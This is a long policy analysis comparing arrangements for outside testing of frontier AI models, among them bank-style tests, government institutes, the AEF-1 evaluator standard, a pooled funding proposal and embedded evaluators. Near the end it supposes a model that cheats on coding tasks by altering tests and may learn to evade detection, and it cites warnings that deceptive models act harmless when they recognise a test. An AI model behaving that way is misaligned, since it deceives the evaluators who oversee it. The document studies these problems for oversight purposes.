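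In exceptional circumstances, DORA lets a bank hire testers who do not meet all the requirements, as long as it takes steps to reduce the resulting risks and records them. The test still goes ahead, whereas the EU's Code of Practice for AI models lets a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator release its model without an outside evaluation. DORA's approach seems better for AI, at least where the missing qualification is a number of references or years of experience. A shortage of qualified testers would be a poor reason to accept one with a serious conflict of interest.

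The 12-week minimum would give AI testers about 60 business days, three times the Code's example of 20. Applying it before every release would be difficult. A bank takes the test every three years and keeps operating throughout, whereas a developer that released four models a year would spend 48 weeks in testing. The developer could instead have a shorter test before each release and a long attack on its live service once a year. But a new model's safeguards might then face their first determined attack months after the public got access, so this approach would suit minor updates better than a big jump in capability.

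Secrecy would also work well in tests of a live service. Testers could open ordinary accounts without telling the staff who look for misuse, which would show whether the developer's monitoring detects a patient attacker and how quickly. Testers who use accounts set up by the developer can't measure this properly. A small control team would have to know about the test, at least to keep the company from reporting the testers to the police.

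Threat intelligence would be useful for testing AI models against only some risks. Banks have years of records of real intrusions for testers to imitate, and AI developers can study how criminals misuse their models for hacking. There is much less evidence of how someone would try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so testers would have to invent more of the scenario.

DORA's confidentiality would suit frontier AI developers in the United States poorly. A bank's supervisor can read the findings and require fixes, so customers have some protection even though they never see the report. American frontier developers have no equivalent supervisor, so the public would depend on what the developers disclosed. The DSA's approach of publishing reports with confidential details removed would work better there.

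None of the three laws stops a company from replacing a tester whose findings it dislikes. A rule for AI could require a developer to get the regulator's consent before dropping a tester, or fix the appointment for several years. With so few firms in the field, a fixed term would also make a bad first choice harder to undo.

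## Testing by the British and American government institutes

Under the three older laws, a company normally chooses and pays its own outside testers. Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests models itself, so the company neither chooses nor pays the tester.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which dates from November 2023, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most accounts of its tests call it CAISI.

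### Public money, voluntary access

Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither depends on contracts from developers. Alder, the imaginary hired firm that sells other consulting to its client, could lose that income by writing a harsh report. A civil servant could write the same report without losing income, and the developer could not hire a more lenient institute the following year.

In Britain, developers still control access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on companies' goodwill, and that Parliament would have to legislate to change this. American testing is also voluntary, whereas the European Commission can demand access to a model under Article 92 of the AI Act. A developer in Britain or the United States can therefore withhold its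 model from a government tester it dislikes, or hand it over only a few days before release.

### The agreements with developers

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

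According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to do joint research with the companies. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and a task force of national security experts called TRAINS gives regular feedback. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of advanced models that were still unreleased.

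The agreements also "support" testing in classified environments. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* makes the stronger claim that the models will be tested there. Testing on government systems could keep the testers' prompts from the developer, as a rule in the EU's Code of Practice also aims to do.

These are better conditions than most hired testers get, and repeated tests of several companies' models should let CAISI compare them. But the announcement does not name the models, state how many days the testers had or describe any findings. It is also unclear whether CAISI attacked the safeguards as well as testing the models without them.

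CAISI also has duties beyond testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made it the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, joint research and best practice. The agreements are meant to encourage voluntary product improvements and to inform officials about international competition in AI. Because CAISI depends on companies to volunteer their models and its job includes working with them, it has a reason to stay on good terms with them even though they don't pay it.

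Less detail is available about the British arrangements. UK AISI has a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, but a research agreement does not necessarily include early access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who call the institute "highly effective", report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release evaluations.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an earlier version of the order on 21 May because he worried it would weaken America's lead over China. He signed a revised version without a ceremony on 2 June, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). The revised order, Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

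The first is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The second is a voluntary framework through which developers can:

- ask the government whether a model is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
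- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure

News reports generally described the 30 days as a period before public release. The text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), places the period before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", which could give the government more time. If the imaginary developer Cedar gave a model to officials on 1 March, to trusted partners on 31 March and to the public on 30 April, officials would have had it for 60 days before the public did.

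However, 30 days is a maximum, so Cedar could give the government the model three days before its partners got it and still be within the framework as the order describes it. The order does not require the government to run any particular test in that time, and it does not mention red-teaming or safeguards.

The rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In working days, those periods compare with other rules as follows:

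| Rule or proposal | Approximate business days |
|---|---|
| Some industry officials' request | 10, at most |
| EU Code of Practice example | 20, as a benchmark |
| Signed order | 21, at most |
| EU bank tests under DORA | 60, at least |
| May draft | 64, at most |

The signed order's time limit is close to the EU's example, and the rejected draft would have allowed a test as long as the ones banks undergo. But developers are more likely to volunteer if the window is shorter.

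The order also changed who was in charge, giving the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI, is only one of the officials they must consult, and BGR reports that the May draft left the Secretary out of that group. Some officials thought the order was giving a new group the work that CAISI already did, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

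### A framework that the public cannot read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and went through it with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the attending companies agreed to the arrangement. The White House did not publish the framework.

Most of what is known about its contents comes from people who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Open models, which anyone can download, are excluded. During a 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take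 part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

Testing a nearly finished model would make the results more relevant, because results for an early version may not apply to the one customers use. But it also leaves the developer little time to fix what the testers find.

There are good reasons to keep the contents of the tests secret. A developer that saw the hacking tasks could train its model on them and distort the results, and some tasks might be useful to criminals. But those reasons don't extend to the rest of the review, and the order classifies only the benchmarking process. The administration could publish the length of the review, the types of access, the risks covered and the conflict-of-interest rules without revealing the tasks. The EU does this for banks, publishing the rules while test findings stay confidential.

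The secrecy matters most when a developer cites a government review as evidence of safety. Suppose Cedar submits a model called Cedar Max and releases it a month later. Any of these might have happened:

- The NSA decided that the model was not covered, so nobody tested it.
- Officials ran a set of hacking tasks for two days and stopped.
- Experts attacked the model and its safeguards for 30 days and found nothing serious.
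- They found a serious weakness and told Cedar in confidence, and Cedar released the model anyway.

Outsiders cannot tell the four cases apart, so they can learn almost nothing from the release about how well the model would withstand an attack. The fourth is possible because the order rules out mandatory licensing. EY also expects officials to raise their concerns confidentially (*Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026).

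Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies the White House did not invite might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. These companies can ask the government whether their model is covered, but customers and independent researchers cannot.

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration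 still declined to produce key documents.

### What is known about individual reviews

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. The pause was still in place in November, when *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

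NIST still publishes work on methods. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives someone with a task. Outsiders can therefore comment on how the government should run such a test, but they can't see how it tested any particular model.

Because of the pause, developers are the main source of information on the reviews, and they and reporters have disclosed more about some reviews than others. The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI said that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government and that, at the government's request, it was starting the release with a small group of trusted partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed the next day.

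The public therefore knows the dates, who asked for the delay and that officials had some contact with the company beforehand. But a preview of capabilities could mean anything from a slide presentation to weeks of testing, and OpenAI's statement does not describe a test, its length or its results.

In early June Anthropic released a public version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, after adding guardrails. On 12 June the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Forlini reports that the government then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. Officials presumably thought the existing protections were too weak, but it is unclear from Forlini's account whether they had broken them or only feared that someone would.

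For Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, Forlini reports only that Google said it had made the model available to the government before release.

None of these accounts gives the number of days that government testers spent with a model, which may have been far fewer than 30.

UK AISI publishes some results. One study found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute did not need the developers' permission to test these models because anyone can download them. Tests of this kind happen after release, when it is too late to keep a dangerous model off the internet.

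The three arrangements compare as follows:

| Question | UK AISI | CAISI agreements | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Government institute, if the developer shares the model | Government institute, if the developer shares the model | Officials from several agencies, if the developer volunteers |
| Payment and ties | Government pays | Government pays; CAISI is also industry's point of contact | Government pays |
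| Access | Pre-release models, by goodwill | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | Closed models, preferably close to release |
| Time | No legal minimum | Not stated in the announcement | Up to 30 days |
| Scope | Risks from advanced AI | National security risks and capabilities | Hacking ability decides which models are covered; the rest is unpublished |
| Publication | Institute publishes some results | Paused in June 2026 | Concerns go to the developer in confidence |

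### Seventeen days without access in Britain

In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report of 24 September that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted the next day that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

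The administration reversed its request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October, citing the Telegraph, that developers could again give Britain early access without angering Washington.

A developer that allowed one week for outside testing could have begun and finished it within those seventeen days, without UK AISI. The episode also shows that an institute relying on developers' goodwill can lose access for reasons unrelated to its tests or conduct. In this case, a foreign government asked the developers to withhold their models, and UK AISI had no legal right to access them.

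### Are governments the most independent testers?

The institutes are the testers least dependent on the developer's money, which matters because companies commonly choose and pay their own assessors. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest "entirely" on evaluations by companies or vendors that they select. That overstates the lack of outside testing, since CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations when the paper appeared, but it is closer to the truth about what the public can check.

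Governments also know things that private testers don't. An intelligence agency may have seen how foreign hackers work, which would help its staff imitate them. Governments can test dangerous capabilities on secure systems. They also have to deal with some of the harm if a model helps someone attack a hospital, so they have their own reasons to want accurate results.

A testing institute can be independent of developers and still be subject to political influence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in about April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI. By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.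 Cairncross had also been among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. In November *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story on PBS News, said that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

A reporting line does not prove that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders could not tell if someone had, because CAISI no longer publishes its reviews.

Political pressure could make an administration that wants to beat China reluctant to delay a popular American model, or make it harsher on a company it is fighting. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who thought the order was a step in the right direction, warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic.

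The worry has some basis. The Pentagon and Anthropic have been in a legal dispute since early 2026, when the administration designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and its director decides which of Anthropic's models the framework covers. California's new law on AI auditors would probably disqualify a private firm from auditing a company it was in a lawsuit with.

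The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because companies saw what happened to Anthropic in June and will not want to refuse. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but it concedes that the export controls may have been legitimate. Its argument is plausible, and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later fits it, although OpenAI might have agreed to the request without that pressure.

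If the argument is right, American testers have more leverage over developers than the order suggests, and more than UK AISI has. This leverage could improve the tests by making it harder for a developer to refuse access or limit it to a few days. But no published rule sets out when the government may use it, and a company that thinks it was treated unfairly may find it difficult to show how the government treated its rivals. The White House denies that it is overseeing all new models and has called that level of control "government overreach".

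The best government test is probably better than a typical commercial one at showing whether a model resists attack, but the public learns less from it. Publishing the dates, the version tested, the state of the safeguards and a short account of the result would fix much of this problem without giving attackers instructions. A legal right of access would protect UK AISI from another request like September's, at least where Parliament could enforce it against American companies.

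Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to help set the requirements for private testing firms, which the UK's accreditation body would certify, and to develop Inspect, its open-source testing software, into an industry standard. Institutes and evaluators in other countries, including the United States, already use Inspect. Certified firms would let testing in Britain continue when a government asked developers to withhold a model, but developers would presumably be choosing and paying their testers again.

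## The evaluators' own conditions: the AEF-1 standard

Developers still choose and pay most private testers, and some of these testers have written their own rules for when such work counts as independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December 2025. The standard's first-named author, Conrad Stosz, is at Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page.

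*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the other founding members as METR, RAND, SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It also reports that the European AI Office endorsed the standard's key provisions.

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so a firm could meet it for one evaluation and not for the next. The evaluator answers a checklist of questions about the conditions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published its answers with its reports.

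### What an evaluator must have

The standard's operating conditions, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises them, are:

- technical access to the model, with open-ended queries as the minimum and access to its internals as the ideal
- enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results
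- openness about the methods

The access condition would rule out a fixed list of requests like the one the imaginary firm Alder ran for its client. But open-ended queries through the ordinary customer interface might satisfy it, although they give less access than even AL1 on Charnock and colleagues' scale.

The condition on control expressly covers methods, unlike the EU Code's definition of independence. Under AEF-1, a developer that wrote the test questions would have taken over part of the evaluator's job.

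### Which ties disqualify and which need only disclosure

The work qualifies only if the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", a condition quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

According to Kalkar and colleagues, people should not take part in an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own equity in the company being evaluated. For many other ties, the evaluator only has to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly, using the checklist as a guide. One checklist question is whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

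Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, thinks the checklist leaves out most of what an ordinary conflict-of-interest policy would cover. The scientific journal PNAS, for example, asks about interests from the previous 48 months, while AEF-1's employment question covers only the present. Other rules are stricter on several of the same ties:

| Tie | Under AEF-1 | A stricter rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
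| A team member works for the developer during the evaluation | The evaluator discloses it | New York City's hiring law disqualifies the auditor |
| A team member left the developer last month | No specific question | California's AB 1405 bars the person for 12 months after a significant role in the matter |
| A team member is discussing a job with the developer | No specific question | AB 1405 forbids seeking or accepting a job during the audit |
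| A rival developer owns part of the evaluator | The evaluator discloses it | American heart associations let a guideline panellist with a tie to a competing product discuss advice but not vote on it |

Bak-Coleman reports that one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with the company about a job. METR still correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. His source is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so the general duty to disclose conflicts can inform readers even where the checklist has no relevant question. But disclosure does not remove the person from the team, and readers cannot measure how much the prospect of a job affected the work.

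A rival's stake in an evaluator creates a different problem. An evaluator that OpenAI partly owned might be too harsh on Anthropic, or might learn about weaknesses that OpenAI would like to know about. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that OpenAI has since chosen Goodfire for its embedded assessment pilots. He has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require disclosure if Anthropic still holds the stake.

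The AI Evaluator Forum tightened some of its terms in September 2026, in an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies and any reward that depends on the findings. It also asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Alder would probably fail the first condition because it sells its client other consulting.

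### Donors and free access

METR states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use significant free access to the companies' models. This is normal for a tester, but a company could withdraw that access.

Bak-Coleman's broader complaint is about the donors who replace company money. He argues that AEF-1 does not make an evaluator disclose its donors' stakes in AI companies. He wrote in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), that many of the Forum's twelve members grew on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made AI risk one of its priorities. He also points to staff who have moved between these groups and the industry.

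*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats grants more favourably, counting them as money under the evaluator's own control because the company that supplies the model cannot cancel them. That is an advantage while the grant lasts, but a donor with a large shareholding in the company could decline to renew it. A question about donors' stakes would therefore be a sensible addition to the checklist.

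### Grading how much an audit can show

The January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues shares at least four authors with AEF-1, including Stosz. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation. The auditing proposal grades how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and speaks mainly to the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline |
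| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | The auditor takes less and less for granted, and at AAL-4 can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels matter most when the findings are reassuring. Suppose Birch, the imaginary firm with the better testing terms, finds a universal jailbreak in a model. It has seen the attack work, so the finding holds even if the company misled it about other things. If Birch finds nothing, the result means little unless it can confirm that it tested the same model and filters that customers use, and at AAL-1 it might have to rely on the company's word for that.

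Brundage and colleagues also want stronger rules on ties than AEF-1's checklist provides. They call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They propose a cooling-off period for people who move between the industry and auditing, which would cover the recent former employees whom AEF-1's employment question misses.

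A government-approved body would set standards for the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Audit findings would lapse automatically once their key assumptions stopped being true, for example after the model changed.

Brundage and colleagues say the field should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but the proposal does not settle who should pay.

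### A common fund to pay evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues have worked out one such way in detail. They start from the credit rating agencies, which banks paid to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Their proposal for AI would let companies pay for evaluation without choosing the evaluator:

1. A law requires companies to pay into a fund in advance, with fees on a sliding scale.
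2. Approved evaluators bid for each job with a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
3. A committee under the fund's administrator picks the evaluator, and compares prices only among bids that meet the technical requirements. The company may object to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but cannot pick a replacement.
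4. The fund pays the evaluator as it completes agreed stages of work. A favourable report earns no bonus, and neither does a longer list of failures.

The administrator would not see the findings. Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

The environmental audit trial that Raji and colleagues cite supports the idea, and American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. The fund should also reduce evaluators' worry about not being invited back, because the company would no longer issue the invitations. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address this worry.

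A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta set up a trust with $130 million to pay for its Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on users' posts. The trust separates the money from Meta's management, but the board still depends on Meta to replenish the trust.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse to handle both accreditation and funding. Kalkar and colleagues would put the fund inside the body that approves evaluators but under separate management, so that different people decide which firms qualify and which get the work.

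### What happens when a developer withholds data

AEF-1 requires evaluators to have enough access, but it cannot make a developer provide it. Kalkar and colleagues propose a neutral arbitration authority to settle disputes over access. An evaluator would record what it needs and why, a developer that objected would have to offer an alternative, and the authority would make a binding decision. If the evaluator still did not receive the evidence, it could report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding.

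One cited case is from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency relied on an outside software developer for data about its automated system. The agency failed to give state auditors credible, complete and timely data, which delayed later audits.

Suppose that Cedar, the imaginary developer, claims its monitoring catches at least 90 percent of attempts to get help with malware. Birch makes 100 attempts through Cedar's chat app and 100 through its coding tool. Cedar shares the monitoring records for the app, which show that the monitoring caught 95 attempts, but refuses to share the records for the coding tool because they contain customers' data.

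If Birch can report only on what it saw, the result is 95 percent and Cedar passes. Birch may mention the missing records in its report, but Cedar can quote the 95 percent without mentioning them.

If "insufficient evidence" is a valid finding, Birch has to consider all 200 attempts. To meet the target, Cedar must have caught at least 180 of them, including at least 85 of the 100 in the coding tool. Depending on the missing records, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 47.5 percent (95 of 200) to 97.5 percent (195 of 200). Birch therefore reports that the app met the target but says it could not assess the claim as a whole.

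If there is an arbitrator, Cedar might propose that Birch come to its premises and read only the records of Birch's own test accounts. The arbitrator agrees, and the records show that Cedar caught 60 attempts in the coding tool. That makes the overall rate 77.5 percent (155 of 200), so Cedar fails.

Withholding the records earns Cedar a pass under the weakest arrangement but only delays a failure under the strongest. Under the middle arrangement, the effect depends on who reads the report. A regulator or customer that insists on a pass would treat "insufficient evidence" much like a failure. If no reader insists on a pass, Cedar would still prefer that finding to a score of 77.5 percent.

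### Testers whom no developer selected

All these proposals assume that someone has appointed the tester. A researcher with an ordinary account has not been appointed and must work under the company's terms of use. Red-teaming also looks like misuse, because the researcher asks for harmful things and tries to get round the filters. The company's monitoring may not distinguish this from criminal behaviour, and the company may close the account just as the test begins to succeed.

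*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* links the call for a legal safe harbour to a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues. A safe harbour is a promise that people who follow certain rules will not face penalties. For AI researchers, it would need to cover both lawsuits and account suspensions, since a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who can no longer access the model. The EU's Code includes both protections, but seemingly only for evaluators the company has accepted.

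Brundage and colleagues recommend that both governments and developers offer "targeted" safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing. Testers would have to follow established best practices to qualify. The protection should also avoid a liability gap, in which nobody is responsible for harm. For instance, if a researcher carelessly published a working jailbreak and someone used it, blanket immunity could leave the victim unable to claim against the researcher.

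One objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Conditions can limit this, such as requiring researchers to tell the company about a flaw before publishing it, and the safe harbour would not protect anyone who used the harmful answer. Some cases would still be hard for a company to judge, because a criminal and a researcher may send identical messages until the researcher reports the flaw.

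Bug bounties, the standing rewards some companies offer for reported flaws, are also open to people the company did not pick. But the company decides which flaws count, how much to pay and usually what the finder may publish. A safe harbour would instead let researchers choose their own question.

Bounties also reverse the usual worry about payment, because finders earn money only if they succeed. This gives them a good incentive to find flaws, but it conflicts with the Forum's rule against rewards that depend on findings, and it produces poor evidence of safety. People who try and fail have no reason to send in a report, so outsiders can't tell whether a bounty programme with few reports reflects a strong model or a lack of interest.

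### Who can evaluate independently at all

AEF-1 assumes that evaluators have enough access to conduct an assessment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines whether they can get that access. It covers 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and records who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, funding and model access it used.

Eight of the projects had an African evaluator whom the researchers could measure against AEF-1. None of the eight documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions for those evaluators. The researchers add that few academic evaluations anywhere would document them all, so the reasons for falling short matter more than the score.

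Only two projects, Sunbird AI's speech recognition tests in Uganda and the South African project SAfriSenti, reached a high degree of independence. Both controlled their design and resources but were limited by money or volunteers. Projects that designed their own tests but relied on companies' free credits reached only partial independence. The researchers acknowledge that this link between resources and independence is partly built into the definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

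None of the benchmarking projects documented having access to a model before release or to the internals of a proprietary model. They could therefore provide evidence only after the developer had decided to release.

The same pattern appeared among governments. In three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the three. The same is true of Canada, so a lack of national wealth can't fully explain the pattern. The documents don't show whether either country chose its role.

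Laws outside the United States and the EU create little demand for independent evaluators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that, of 136 provisions, 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap. Independent review was concentrated in financial supervision and data protection, where regulators already used it.

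### Scarcity, social ties and cost

Strict conditions are of little use if nobody can meet them. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If five developers each released six models a year, and each model needed a 20-day outside evaluation for each of the four risks in the EU's Code, they would need 120 evaluations a year. A team working 250 days a year could do about 12, so ten teams would have no time to develop new methods. Exemptions for minor releases would reduce the number, but few existing teams could cover all four risks.

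The shortage also weighs against the tighter rules on ties that Bak-Coleman wants, because a 48-month look-back would exclude many more people than California's 12-month one. Evaluators could also let people who recently left a developer advise a team without writing its conclusions, much as the heart associations do with panellists who have conflicts of interest.

Social ties between evaluators and developers' staff are harder to regulate than shareholdings, because friends may overlook the same problems without being dishonest. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Forum member, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

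Appointing several evaluators with different backgrounds, as the Forum's letter recommends, would help, but it would use more of the scarce testers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest teams that include both specialists in the field where people will use the system and people who are good at breaking models. They also propose testing evaluators' skills on sample cases, so that newcomers can show their ability without having worked at a developer. No organization yet certifies AI evaluators in this way.

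The fund would cost companies more than the evaluations alone, because the fees would also pay for administration, repeat tests, training and public reporting. Kalkar and colleagues do not estimate the total. Many of the bodies in their plan do not exist yet, including the fund's administrator and the authority that would approve evaluators, and a mandatory fund would need new legislation. AEF-1's checklist costs very little by comparison, and an evaluator can use it now if the developer agrees to its conditions.

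## Anthropic's evaluators with employee-like access

Evaluators usually have to negotiate for the access that AEF-1 requires. In October 2026, Anthropic brought in a team from METR as embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with roughly the same access as its staff.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an arrangement in which evaluators would normally sit in the developer's offices, inspect live systems, read internal documents and interview staff. Their access would match that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. The developer would have to give a reason for refusing any request.

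### What a test of the finished model can miss

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an online interface before release, when the developer's own staff may already have been using them for months. A January 2025 post listed in METR's *Updates* argued that testing before release does not adequately manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. The incidents that led to the White House Accord support this argument, since they happened during the companies' internal testing.

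Some risks also depend on the systems around the model. Developers run AI agents on their own computers and use other software to monitor them. An evaluator who can only send requests to the model can't tell whether that monitoring works or what an agent could access.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, warns that a deceptive model that can recognise tests could look harmless during evaluations and act differently after release. It argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including white-box access.

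Access during development would also help evaluators interpret a low rate of cheating in a finished model. Suppose a developer called Cedar notices, halfway through training, that its model cheats on 8 percent of coding tasks by altering the tests. Cedar penalises the cheating it detects, and the rate falls to 0.5 percent. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat in ways that Cedar's detector misses. An outsider who tests only the finished model sees the low figure. An evaluator who was there during training would know about the 8 percent and could check the final model with a different detector.

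Apollo Research concedes that outsiders can't match a developer's knowledge of its own training runs. It argues that they should still have access because understanding how a model comes to scheme (to pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative) takes skills that model builders don't necessarily have. One outside group could develop those skills and use them at several companies, but only if such reviews become normal practice.

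Embedded evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, or evidence of wrongdoing that ends up in court, and the developer's employees have to spend time helping them. *Embedded Assessments* suggests supervising evaluators, limiting what they take off the premises and requiring a cooling-off period in their contracts. Evaluators who know a developer's secrets are also a target for thieves. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

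In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The exercise was small, but testing the model through an online interface would not have found weaknesses in a monitoring system that only Anthropic's staff could see.

### Amodei's pledge and the comparison with banks

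In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*), naming METR as an example. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later made a similar pledge.

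Amodei argued that companies could not verify one another's promises to slow down without evaluators who had employee-like access. He cited banking, where regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

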